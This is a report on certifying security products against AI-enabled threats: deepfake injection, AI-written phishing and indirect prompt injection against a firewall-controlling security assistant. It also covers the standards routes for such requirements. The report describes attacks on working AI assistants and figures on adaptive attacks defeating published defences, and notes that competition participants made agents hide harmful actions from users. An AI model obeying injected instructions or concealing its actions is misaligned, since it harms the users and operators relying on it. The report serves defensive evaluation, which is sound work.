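The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/798* (April 2026) makes parts of these rules binding when some people join the European Digital Identity Wallet, a government-backed app for proving identity. It covers applicants who already have an electronic identity at the "substantial" level and need extra checks to reach "high". The product must read the reference photo from the document's chip and authenticate the chip. The chip's data carries the issuing country's digital signature, which a forger cannot produce even if they can print a perfect passport page.

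The regulation accepts either "passive" or "active" authentication. Passive authentication checks the signature on the chip's data, but a copy of the data would carry the same signature. Active authentication can expose a cloned chip because it makes the chip prove that it holds a secret key. A buyer worried about injected chip data should ask which method the product uses.

The European Commission also excludes electronic identities that were issued based on an automated face comparison. Otherwise, an impostor whose deepfake fooled one such check could use the resulting identity and the same deepfake to pass the next.

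Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* predicts that the wallet rules will increase demand for High-level injection tests. The rules may soon change again, because ETSI is turning its specification into a full European standard, EN 319 461. Innovatrics, a company that sells identity checks, says in *ETSI TS 119 461* that the July 2026 version was still a draft under review.

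In the United States, NIST finalised its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, SP 800-63-4, in 2025. They cover identity proofing and login for government services, and this edition added controls against injection and forged media. The guidelines are for organisations that run a service, so a laboratory would have to turn the controls into product tests.

### Fakes from unfamiliar generators

A deepfake detector learns from examples, but an attacker may use a generator built after the detector was trained. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (Erukude, Marella and Veluru, 2026) cites the benchmark Deepfake-Eval-2024, which tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online. The detectors' AUC was 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images than on older benchmarks.

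AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random genuine item. Perfect detection scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A video detector that scored 0.96 on an older benchmark would fall to 0.48, which is no better than guessing.

Those figures describe open-source detectors. Commercial detectors did better on the same benchmark, though not as well as human forensic analysts. The bank also has advantages over a detector of online fakes because it chooses the resolution, receives the video before social media has compressed it, and can ask the applicant to perform an action. Generators and detectors have both changed since 2024, so the benchmark is better evidence that detectors generalise poorly than of how any current product would perform.

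A requirement could address the problem directly. **Like the later example for email, this wording is an illustration and its numbers are placeholders.**

> With its camera checks switched off, the product shall reject at least 95 percent of injected face videos from each of five generators that the developer did not use in training. At the same settings, it shall reject at most 3 percent of genuine users.

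The laboratory would choose the generators and keep them secret until the developer had submitted the final version. The requirement would apply to each generator separately, because a detector could have a high average and still accept most fakes from one generator. The genuine users should include people with old phones and poor lighting, because a strict detector is most likely to wrongly reject their blurred videos.

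There is not yet a common format for such results. ISO/IEC project 26655, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, aims to make test results comparable and repeatable, but it is at an early stage. It excludes the security of the whole system, so it would complement an injection test rather than replace it.

Random challenges are another defence. If the app asks for five different head movements in a random order, there are 120 possible sequences, so an impostor with one prepared video has less than a 1 percent chance of having the right one. But a live deepfake follows whatever movements the impostor makes, so the number of sequences hardly matters. ISO/IEC argues that challenges still help because live fakes have more visible flaws, which unusual angles or a hand in front of the face can expose. Each generation of tools is likely to produce fewer of these flaws, so the laboratory should repeat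 this part of the test with current live tools.

Voice is harder to protect. According to Erukude and colleagues, an attacker can clone a voice from less than 30 seconds of audio. Asking a caller to read random words stops an attacker from using an old recording, but a cloned voice can say the words too. A bank that identifies callers by voice cannot control the caller's microphone, and the telephone network removes much of the detail that a detector could use. ETSI's detailed requirements cover only faces. Until detectors have been shown to work against unfamiliar generators on real telephone audio, a voice match should not be enough to authorise a payment.

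### Phishing messages written by language models

Phishing emails trick people into revealing a password, opening a malicious file or sending money. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 people. About 54 percent of recipients clicked the link in personalised emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself, the same share as for emails by human experts. For generic phishing emails, the share was 12 percent.

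With an average of only 25 people per group, the study was too small to detect a modest difference between the AI and the experts, but the gap between either of them and the generic emails is much too large to be chance. The main change for defenders is that AI lowers the cost of researching each target, which used to limit how many such emails an attacker could send. The study also found that a language model could recognise phishing emails, catching more than 90 percent with few false alarms, but did not test a commercial filter handling a company's mail.

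An email filter required to detect messages written by AI would also flag legitimate email, because many honest people now write with AI. Suppose a company receives 50,000 emails a day, including 20,000 legitimate ones written with AI and 40 phishing emails written with AI. A detector that recognises 95 percent of AI text would flag 38 of the phishing emails and 19,000 of the legitimate ones. Only 0.2 percent of the flagged emails would be phishing, even if the detector never flagged an email written without AI.

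A better requirement would test whether AI helps a phishing email get through:

> The product shall block at least 95 percent of phishing emails that a language model has rewritten. Its detection rate for these emails shall be at most 2 percentage points lower than its rate for the originals. It shall block at most 0.1 percent of legitimate emails, including those written with AI.

The evaluator would collect recent phishing emails and have several language models rewrite each one for a particular recipient, keeping the sender, the link and the request. Because only the wording changes, any difference in detection comes from the rewriting. If the filter catches 97 percent of the originals and 80 percent of the rewritten versions, it probably relies on clumsy phrasing or on seeing the same text many times. The evaluator should send every version separately, since a filter that recognises bulk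 mail could otherwise catch the emails just because they were sent together.

Some of the test emails should contain no link or attachment, because an attacker can instead ask the recipient to phone a number and then use a cloned voice on the call. The email filter cannot inspect the call, so the Security Target should state that the product does not protect against attacks made during it.

### Protections that work whoever made the fake

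All these detectors have to keep up with generators. Some other protections do not depend on how realistic the fake is.

For email, the product can check whether the domain in the sender's address authorised the message, and reject unauthorised messages if the domain's owner has asked receivers to do so. This check doesn't depend on the message's wording, so writing the message with a language model doesn't help an attacker pass it. An attacker can still register a similar domain or break into a real account, so the product also has to check the content.

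For identity checks, the capture device can sign each video with a key in protected hardware, and the bank can reject any video without a valid signature. To inject a video, an attacker must then compromise the device or extract the key, which is a conventional security problem with established tests. Signing doesn't detect a mask or a screen in front of the genuine camera, so the presentation test remains necessary. Requiring a signature also excludes people whose devices lack suitable hardware, including most users of ordinary webcams. The injection standards don't cover the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms, so a profile would have to add requirements for the signing key from the Common Criteria catalogue.

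The strongest logins do not rely on anything an attacker can imitate or talk a user into revealing. With a passkey, the user's device holds a secret key and signs a fresh challenge tied to the website's real address. Even if a convincing phishing email leads the user to a fake site, the device will not produce a signature that the real site accepts. Under NIST's guidelines, services must offer phishing-resistant login at the middle assurance level and require it at the highest. An evaluator can test this protection by building a fake site that relays everything to the real one and confirming that the login fails. The test does not require predicting what future AI generators will produce.

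But a new customer has no passkey yet, and a customer who loses every device may have to prove their identity again. Innovatrics points out that if an impostor registers in someone else's name, a strong login protects the impostor's account. The face check therefore still matters for enrolment and account recovery. A profile for a login product should cover recovery, because otherwise an attacker could skip the passkey by claiming to have lost it and showing the bank a deepfake.

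Secure logins also do not stop attackers from persuading people to act. Erukude and colleagues describe a 2024 fraud in Hong Kong that cost a multinational company $25 million after an employee joined a video meeting with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other coworkers. The employee was authorized to use the payment system. A payment product could show a second person the amount and recipient of any large transfer to a new account, then require that person to approve it with their own passkey. The evaluator would test that rule in the same way whether the person requesting the money was real or synthetic.

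## What should be required of products that contain a generative model?

Some security products use a generative model to read evidence, advise analysts and take action. Suppose a company buys its security team an assistant that reads alerts, log entries and emails that staff have reported as suspicious. It summarises incidents, answers analysts' questions and can change firewall rules, for example to block an address from which someone is trying thousands of passwords. The vendor got the assistant's language model from another company.

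### Why the evidence is also the way in

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the assistant's chat window, which requires an account or a stolen session. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in an email or log entry, and the assistant reads them later while working for someone else.

An outsider can get text to an AI assistant that analyses security logs without having an account. When someone tries to log in under a false username, the server records that username, and the attacker can choose every character of it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that this takes no extra effort from the attacker, because defenders record attacks on purpose. The company cannot just keep the attacker's text away from the assistant, because the assistant has to analyse that text as evidence.

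Databases once had a similar flaw, called SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into a form and the database ran them. Developers fixed it by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains why the same fix does not work inside a language model. Natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

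The assistant also faces four other threats:

| Threat | How it could arise in the assistant |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Someone with an analyst's account gets past the model's restrictions and has it write malware |
| Data leakage | The assistant includes a password from a log in a web search, or shows a junior analyst emails that the analyst may not open |
| Supply-chain compromise | The model contains a backdoor, or a feed of threat reports contains false information |
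| Resource exhaustion | An attacker triggers thousands of alerts with long log entries, and the alert about the real attack waits in the queue |

### Attacks on working assistants

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants through calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, using only their own accounts, while the victims used the assistants as usual. In most of the attacks, the user asked about upcoming meetings, and the assistant read an invitation whose title contained instructions. It then deleted an appointment, opened an apartment's windows, started a video call or sent meeting titles to an outside server.

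Google had tried to contain such attacks by dividing the work among several agents and letting only a central model start those agents. This failed because the calendar agent passed its output, including the attacker's instructions, to the central model. The security assistant should therefore be required to treat anything derived from untrusted text as untrusted, including its own summaries.

Nassi and colleagues rated ten of their 14 threats (about 71 percent) as high, very high or critical risks, although their headline figure is 73 percent. A moderately skilled attacker could carry out most of the attacks in less than a day with a laptop and the victim's email address. After the researchers reported the problem, Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and injection detectors.

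Nassi and colleagues estimate that a set of countermeasures would reduce every risk to medium or lower, assuming that an attacker would then need expert skills, a cluster of graphics processors and several months. Even then, the likelihood score is 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which their scale changes from "unlikely" to "moderately likely". A laboratory would have to attack the product with the countermeasures in place to test these assumptions.

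Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small model, in a role much closer to the running case. The model labelled artificial log entries, summarised them or recommended a response to them. For each task, they tried four kinds of injected text against four levels of defence, with 120 malicious entries in each of the 48 combinations.

Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label an attack harmless. When the attacker used false claims of authority and there was no defence, the model labelled 68 percent of the malicious entries harmless. Marking the log fields as untrusted data cut this to 15 percent, but it rose to 33 percent when the model's answer was also restricted to a few fixed choices. Adding a defence can therefore make an attack more successful, so a laboratory should test the combination of defences in the product that the vendor will sell.

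Summaries were the weakest point. Text that imitated the log's format succeeded in 96 percent of cases without defences, and in 38 percent with fixed choices. The model usually left the attack out or played it down, which an analyst would find harder to notice than a false statement that the attack was harmless. Pandey and Bhujang report that the strongest defence lowered the average success rate from 26.6 to 11.8 percent, but that average includes attacks that never worked.

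A larger test, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), covered 13 more capable models. It was a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts. In most scenarios, participants had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user in the final reply. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation before writing their attack, which an outsider usually cannot. But successes accumulated at a steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

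Agents that run computer systems can do much more damage than a bad summary can. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which false entries in monitoring data led such agents to compromise the systems they managed. Cleaning the data according to its expected structure blocked these attacks without harming normal performance. That approach suits fields that should contain only a number or an address, but it is less suited to emails, which can contain almost any text.

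### Training, filters and labels

Developers can filter text before the model reads it, label which parts are untrusted, or train the model to ignore injected instructions. All three can make attacks less likely to succeed, but none guarantees that the model will ignore every injected instruction.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them. Some were designed against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get past a model's restrictions. The researchers chose and adapted an attack for each defence. The automated attacks proposed a text, scored the result and used the score to improve the next text. More than 500 people also competed to beat some of the defences.

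| Kind of defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Labels and prompt wording | Above 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching; up to 98% for RPO |
| Training against known attacks | 100% for StruQ and Circuit Breakers; 96% for MetaSecAlign |
| Filters | Above 90% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor; 71% for PIGuard |
| Secret checks that the attacker supposedly does not know about | 95% for MELON when the attacker knew its design, 76% otherwise; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

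Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against the defenses Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. A requirement to block a published list of malicious texts would be nearly worthless, because a vendor could meet it with a product that fails once an attacker rewrites those texts.

The study implies that a laboratory's evaluators should know how the defence works and keep adapting their attacks to it. They should use human attackers as well as automated tools. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them, though the comparison was uneven because hundreds of people competed against one search method. Evaluators should also check whether a firewall rule changed instead of asking another model to judge, because Nasr and colleagues found that attackers can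 fool automated judges too.

The results do not show how difficult each attack was, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure the minimum effort. An evaluator would still need to record time, expertise and the other factors to calculate an attack potential.

Newer models resist injection better. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in 2.0 percent of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. This is progress, but an outsider can make many more attempts by sending the security assistant thousands of log entries. In one test of Opus 4.5, the success rate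 rose from 4.7 percent for a single attempt to 63 percent for a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

A vendor that uses another company's model also depends on what that company discloses. In an early 2026 comparison by VentureBeat, only one developer published success rates by number of attempts and with its safeguards on and off.

Filters can slow a product down and still miss attacks. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of adding one to a security assistant much like the running case. With the filter, the system recognised 94.5 percent of 200 malicious texts, up from 25 percent, and raised one false alarm in 1,000 ordinary log lines. But the median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. At that speed, a system handling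 one request at a time could process only about 6,100 a day, which would help an attacker who wanted to create a backlog. Most of the malicious texts came from public collections, and nobody adapted them to the filter, so the result is weak evidence of how well the filter would work against a determined attacker.

A requirement for training, filters or labels can therefore only set a maximum success rate for attackers with a stated budget and a stated level of knowledge about the product.

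### Limits that do not depend on the model

A vendor can assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model, and put a separate program between the model and the firewall to check every requested action against fixed rules. An evaluator can test this program by replacing the model with a test program that makes every harmful request the interface allows. If the checking program refuses them all, the result holds whatever wording an attacker uses to fool the model.

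An analysis of a healthcare assistant in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) supports this placement. It traced how conventional attacks, attacks on the model and prompt injections could lead to the same harm, and found that many paths passed through a few shared points. In the running case, the connection to the firewall is such a point. A check there would also limit an attacker who had broken into the assistant's server, if the check ran outside that server.

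#### Privileges

The simplest limit is on what the assistant can do. In Koutidis and colleagues' system, the model chooses from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling a user account. It supplies the address or account name, but a separate program checks that value and writes the command. An attacker who controls the model can still choose a harmful action from the list but cannot add a new one.

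In a live test with 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions. Koutidis and colleagues required manual approval for all of them and carried out none. Thirty-six correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address. One proposed stopping the wrong process, but the checking program would have rejected it because the target had the wrong format. The other four proposed blocking an address when the right action was to disable an account, and the format check could not catch them because they were valid. The list limited the possible damage, but the model could still choose the wrong action from it.

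#### Information flow

Rules on information flow limit where data can go after the assistant has read something untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) precisely defines what such rules should achieve for agents that fix a plan from the user's request before they read any untrusted text. It compares the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and checks but never follows injected instructions. The real agent is secure if an attacker who uses injection learns no more about the user's secrets than the attacker could learn from the imaginary one.

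The comparison excludes information that the product already discloses as part of its task. For example, if a calendar assistant tells anyone who requests a meeting when its owner is free, an injection that reveals only those times adds no leak, but one that also reveals a password reset code does.

Dongol proves that an agent meets this definition if, before it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool that an injection could use. If the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses the ability to send messages, an injection in the email can make it send the secret before it loses that ability. A proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, verified the result.

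The proof applies to the security assistant only if each injection triggers only one action and the model does not use a secret or the checking program's replies to decide when to obey. The definition covers only leaks, so an injection that opens a port without revealing anything would not violate it. An agent that refuses every action would also satisfy the definition, so an evaluator has to test separately whether the assistant still does its job.

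Restricting information flow has drawbacks. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from, completed 77 percent of the tasks in a benchmark under attack, with no successful injections of the kinds it was designed to stop. An undefended agent completed 84 percent. CaMeL also used almost three times as much text per task. They warn that such systems usually trust whatever the user types, which is a mistake if an analyst pastes in a suspicious email.

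#### Approval and logging

The security assistant has to change firewall rules after reading logs, so it cannot lose that ability before it reads them and needs human approval for the changes instead. Dongol shows that the approval must cover the exact action. If an administrator approves "one firewall change", an injection can use that approval for a different change before the intended one happens. If the administrator approves "block 203.0.113.7 for 24 hours", the injection can use the approval only for that change. Even then, an attacker who can see exactly when the change happens may learn a little about the assistant's data.

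An evaluator can check that no rule changes without approval, but cannot guarantee that a tired administrator will notice a bad rule. The product should therefore ask for approval rarely and show the actual rule, not just the model's description of it. In a competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, participants made agents hide harmful actions from users thousands of times, so the model's description is poor evidence of what it is about to do.

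Logging helps investigators find the email or log entry that caused an attack, although it does not stop the attack. Full copies of everything the assistant reads would take a lot of storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends recording identifiers, labels and hashes (short fingerprints of the content), with pointers to the originals. An evaluator can check whether these records are complete and whether the assistant can alter them.

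### Requirements for the security assistant

The table gives example requirements for the running case. **They do not come from a published profile, and the numbers are placeholders.** "Test program" means the program the evaluator substitutes for the language model.

| Requirement | Evaluator's test |
|---|---|
| **Privileges.** Without approval, the assistant shall be able only to block an outside address that the detection rules flagged in the current alert, for at most 24 hours. It shall block at most 20 addresses an hour and none on the administrator's protected list | Have the test program request other changes, unflagged addresses, protected addresses and a 21st block within an hour. Confirm that the firewall makes none of these changes |
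| **Approval.** Any other change shall take effect only after an administrator approves the exact rule on a screen that the model cannot alter. Each approval shall work once and expire after ten minutes | Alter the rule after approval, use an approval twice and use one after eleven minutes |
| **Information flow.** After reading an email, alert, log entry or pasted text, the assistant shall not send data to any outside server except the one that runs the model. This shall apply until the task ends and the product erases its working memory | Plant artificial passwords in the logs. Have the test program try to send them out through searches, messages, links and images, and record all outgoing traffic |
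| **User permissions.** The assistant shall not show users data, or take actions for them, beyond their own permissions | Sign in as a junior analyst and have the test program request restricted emails and actions |
| **Escalation.** Every alert that the detection rules rate as serious shall reach an analyst, whatever the assistant concludes | Have the test program label every alert harmless |
| **Resources.** The assistant shall spend at most 60 seconds on an alert. An alert that has waited ten minutes shall go to an analyst without a summary | Submit 10,000 alerts with long log entries, followed by one serious alert |
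| **Supply chain.** The product shall load only a model version that the vendor has signed and shall not run code contained in a model file | Change one byte of the model file, then try a signed test file that contains a harmless program |
| **Logging.** The product shall record which texts the assistant read, what it requested and who approved it. The assistant shall not be able to alter the record | Trace a blocked address back to the log entry that caused it, then have the test program try to delete the record |

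The first requirement limits the damage to 480 blocked addresses at a time, because each block lasts at most a day. The condition that the detection rules must have flagged the address prevents a leak. Without it, an attacker who owned 256 addresses could assign one to each possible character and have the assistant block the address that matches each character of a password. By checking which addresses still worked, the attacker could learn 20 characters an hour. With the condition, the attacker learns at most whether the assistant blocked the flagged address.

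If another company runs the model, that company receives the logs and any passwords in them. The product can remove data in a known format, such as card numbers, before sending a log. An evaluator can test this with planted examples. The product cannot reliably recognise every secret in ordinary text, so the Security Target should state that the model's operator may see some secrets.

As with updates to a malware detector, a valid signature on the model does not rule out a backdoor, so the product has to meet the other requirements even if the model is malicious from the start.

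None of these requirements ensures that the assistant's summaries are accurate. For that, the author has to set a success rate:

> The assistant's summary shall report the attack in at least 98 percent of serious incidents when the evidence contains no instructions planted by an outsider, and in at least 95 percent of the same incidents when it does.

The evaluator would test the product with its real model and with attacks adapted to it. Requirements for misuse also need success rates, because an analyst may have good reasons to ask how an exploit works. A limit on how often the assistant helps with forbidden requests should come with a limit on how often it refuses legitimate ones.

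### Counting a harmful decision as a break-in

In a conventional penetration test, the tester tries to steal a password, take over a server or reach restricted data. A tester who persuades the assistant to dismiss a serious alert has done none of these things, so the test report might record no successful attack.

Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, propose instead that the tester succeeds by making the AI violate one of the system's operational objectives, using only the access that a stated attacker would have. Taking over a server still counts if it leads to such a violation, but the tester can also succeed without doing so.

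Their main example is a security assistant that must not downgrade a serious incident, close it or leave it out of a report without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation. The tester first runs an alert without malicious text to confirm that the assistant handles it correctly. The tester then adds instructions to something an outsider could influence, such as a web page or log entry, and repeats the test several times. The test report records the model version and settings, what the assistant read and did, and how often the attack succeeded.

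The comparison run separates the effect of an attack from ordinary mistakes. Suppose the assistant reports 98 of 100 serious incidents in that run and 90 when the evidence contains injected text. Two of the ten failures would probably have happened anyway, so the attack accounts for about eight. Allahbakhsh and colleagues have a separate category for attacks that change the assistant's behaviour without violating an objective, for example by making a summary less polite.

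The proposal consists of an argument and a worked example, without a reported trial. It fits the Common Criteria well, because a Security Target must already list the assets and threats before testing starts. The difficulty is writing a precise enough objective. If the objective were "the assistant shall give good advice", the tester and the vendor could argue about every result.

NSS Labs (2026), a product-testing company, takes a broader approach to products that protect other companies' AI systems, such as the filter in front of the security assistant. Its methodology, released on April 28, covers eight areas:

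- resistance to prompt injection,
- prevention of data theft,
- resilience,
- accuracy in enforcing policies,
- security of agents and their tools,
- monitoring and audit records,
- speed and capacity,
- compatibility with different models.

NSS Labs says it will run hundreds of thousands of attack variations and will not show vendors all the test cases in advance, which makes it harder to tune a product to the test. However, running many prepared variations is not the same as studying one product and repeatedly adjusting the attack, and NSS Labs does not say whether its testers will adapt their attacks in this way.

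It tests each product only against the features its vendor has publicly documented. That is fair to specialised products, but a filter that does not protect agents could do well because its vendor never claimed that it did. A buyer would need to compare the tested features with the threats to its own assistant, as it would with a Security Target.

### Is high assurance possible yet?

The case against certifying such products at high assurance today is strong. Suppose a Security Target claimed that the assistant never follows injected instructions. The attacks on Gemini took a proficient attacker (3 points) less than a day (0), with public knowledge, unlimited opportunity and standard equipment (0 each). The total of 3 would fail the product even at AVA_VAN.1. If attacking a better model required an expert (6) and a month (4), the score would rise to 10, still too low for AVA_VAN.3.

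The extra access that evaluators get at higher levels would help less than usual, because they cannot tell from a language model's billions of parameters how it will respond to a new email. OpenAI has described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted by Narisetty and colleagues).

The vendor should not make that claim about the model. It can instead claim that the assistant cannot open a port without approval, and enforce this with a small conventional program that an evaluator can read and test thoroughly. Parts of such a program can also be mathematically proved correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents software that runs AI agents and tracks where their data came from, with computer-checked security guarantees.

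There is still little evidence of how well these controls work under attack. Narisetty and colleagues note that researchers have tested most of them only against fixed sets of attacks, as they once did with the filters and training methods that later failed. In their own small trial, they tested Progent, a system that checks each action against rules. It reduced the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack adapted to Progent did no better, at 2.6 percent. But they used only one fairly weak model and one handwritten attack. Even a 4.2 percent success rate is too high for a product that controls a firewall. The remaining attacks may have succeeded because Progent's rules were too loose, or because the attacks used actions that the task needed. In either case, a laboratory has to evaluate the rules as well as the program that enforces them.

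The reply is right about the controls if the Security Target treats the model as a possible attacker instead of assuming that it "works as intended". A high-assurance certificate could then show that an injected email cannot open the firewall, but not that the assistant will notice the attack described in that email. The company would still need analysts to read the serious alerts themselves.

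## Where in the standards can the requirements go, and who is writing them?

Suppose a certification body wants every firewall evaluator to use a language model to search for programming errors, because attackers can now do the same. It could put that instruction in five places, from one laboratory's test plan to the standard itself. The table lists these options from fastest to slowest.

| Place | Who decides | What it binds | Recognition in other countries |
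|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's test plan | The laboratory, overseen by the certification body | One evaluation | Other countries accept the certificate as usual, but their laboratories need not run the test |
| A scheme's interpretation or state-of-the-art document | A national certification body or, for EUCC, the European Commission | Every evaluation of that type in the scheme | EUCC documents apply in all member states. A national note applies only in its own scheme |
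| A Protection Profile or module | Usually a technical community, then the schemes that endorse its work | Every product that claims conformance | Widest if an international community wrote the profile |
| Application notes to the evaluation method | National standards bodies, which vote on an ISO/IEC text | Laboratories in schemes that adopt the notes | Every scheme can use the same text, but none has to |
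| A new class in the standard | The same national bodies | Nothing, until a profile or Security Target selects a requirement from it | Every scheme can use the same wording |

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement sets further limits. Its members ordinarily accept one another's results only up to AVA_VAN.2. They can accept AVA_VAN.3 if the evaluation follows a collaborative Protection Profile, which an international technical community writes and the members endorse. An EUCC certificate at AVA_VAN.5 is valid throughout the EU, but the United States does not have to accept the part above AVA_VAN.2. Mutual recognition is still a problem, judging by the title of the last panel at ICCC in 2026, "Common Criteria Challenges in Mutual Recognition: Is It Getting Any Better?"

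### How each route works

A laboratory can add the language-model search within days. Under ND-iTC's method for firewalls, evaluators already use automated tools and study the product themselves, and a laboratory could count the search as either. If the model finds an attack that needs only Basic attack potential, the firewall fails at AVA_VAN.1, even though no rule required the search. But other laboratories can skip the search, and developers, who usually pay for evaluations, have a reason to prefer a laboratory that skips it.

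A scheme document removes that choice within the scheme. Machine learning entered smart card evaluation this way, through ENISA's document for EUCC and BSI's side-channel guideline. But such documents accumulate. The CCUF, a users' forum whose members mostly help write Protection Profiles, complained that the errata and interpretations for the 2022 edition run to 263 pages and make the standard hard to apply (CCUF, 2026). A vendor may also be able to avoid a national rule by certifying its product in a country without one.

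A Protection Profile can change what the product must do as well as how the laboratory tests it. Profile writers don't have to wait for ISO/IEC to add AI to the Common Criteria catalogue, because they can write "extended" requirements when the catalogue has nothing suitable. The firewall module's main requirement, FFW_RUL_EXT.1, is one of these, as "EXT" indicates. A profile for malware detectors could therefore already require that administrators be able to restore an earlier model.

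The main thing missing is a group to write such a profile. CCUF lists nine technical communities, including ones for networks, biometrics and databases, but none for AI. The agenda for its April 2026 workshop named AI as a possible subject for a new one. NIAP requires exact conformance, so for vendors in its scheme, a profile or module is the only practical route to a new functional requirement.

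Application notes have a wider scope because they can apply to any type of product. ISO/IEC 18045 divides the evaluator's job into work units, such as searching public sources for possible vulnerabilities. A note explains how to carry out a work unit for a particular technology. It normally clarifies an existing duty without creating a new one, so each scheme still has to decide whether its laboratories must follow it.

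Adding a new class to the standard takes longest, since the 2022 and 2026 editions were four years apart, and the class has no effect until someone uses it. Its advantage is that it gives profiles common wording. If two profiles each write their own requirement for restoring a model, a buyer has to work out whether the two requirements mean the same thing.

An author can also split an instruction between two places if some parts will go out of date sooner than others. For example, the duty to search the software with an AI tool could go in a profile or application note. The list of approved tools would go in a scheme document, which the certification body could revise every few months without reopening the profile.

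### ISO/IEC 26160 and its limits

The working group ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (WG 3) maintains ISO/IEC 15408 and 18045. It began a preliminary study of AI evaluation in April 2024 and now uses the study as an "incubator" for new projects, according to its *WG3_LIAISON_STATEMENT_TO_CCUF_Nurnberg_March_2026* (2026). The study has produced two standards projects so far. ISO/IEC 25959 is the proposed attack-potential table for deep learning. ISO/IEC 26160 is broader and would adapt the Common Criteria to products with AI functionality.

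The vote on the 26160 proposal closed in November 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP 26160*, a page from Serbia's standards institute. DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI 26160* dates the start of the project to February 3, 2026. ISO describes three kinds of content:

- notes on how to apply the standard's assurance requirements to AI,
- notes on the evaluator's work units in ISO/IEC 18045,
- an extended class of functional requirements for AI.

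Such notes could settle questions that the current text leaves open. For example, the standard calls for a developer to give each version of a product a unique label, and a note could explain whether each new model counts as a new version when a malware detector retrains itself every night. The functional class is less certain, because ISO's abstract says only that the document "considers" such requirements. The class would also start out in a separate document, so authors would cite it as an extension until a later edition of the standard included it.

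Arnold Abromeit of Germany edits the text, with co-editors from the United States, South Korea and, subject to approval, China. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026) asked them for a first working draft by June 12 and set July 31 as the deadline for comments. It also mentions development tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months, which would put publication in August 2027, February 2028 or February 2029 if counted from February 2026. Projects can also run late, and at the Nuremberg meeting WG 3 requested nine more months for another of its standards.

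The scope of 26160 is AI inside the product. It does not extend to attackers who use AI against a product that has none.

| Case | Within the scope of 26160? | Other guidance |
|---|---|---|
| An altered file fools a malware detector | Yes | ISO/IEC 25959 may help with scoring |
| An email gives instructions to a security assistant | Yes | None yet in the Common Criteria |
| A deepfake fools a face check | Only the model that judges the face | Biometric standards |
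| A neural network recovers a smart card's key | No | ENISA's smart card document |
| A language model finds an error in a firewall's code | No | Only the general rules on attack potential |

The last row matters most because it could apply to almost any product. Even if 26160 were published now, laboratories would still have no agreed tests for rating such an attack, and profile writers would have no standard description of an attacker who uses a language model.

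The narrow scope is defensible. The standard already has a place for the attacker's skills and a method for scoring effort, but it has very little on learned behaviour, so the AI component most needs new text. Combining the two subjects would probably have delayed both. But somebody still has to write the guidance on attackers, and none of the other projects that WG 3 highlighted in March 2026 covers it.

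One of those projects could matter a great deal for AI components. WG 3 is studying whether the concept of a target of evaluation, which the standard treats as a product on the customer's premises, still suits cloud services, AI and processor designs that a buyer loads onto a programmable chip. The security assistant is a difficult case because another company runs its language model and can replace it without shipping anything to the customer. WG 3 may propose a new definition of "target of evaluation" or "IT product" as a result of the study, but any change would have to wait for the next edition. In March, WG 3 extended the study by six months.

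### Proposals at the 2026 conference

At ICCC in Rome, specialists presented several ways to evaluate products that contain AI. For three of them, only a short abstract is public, so it is too early to judge how well they would work.

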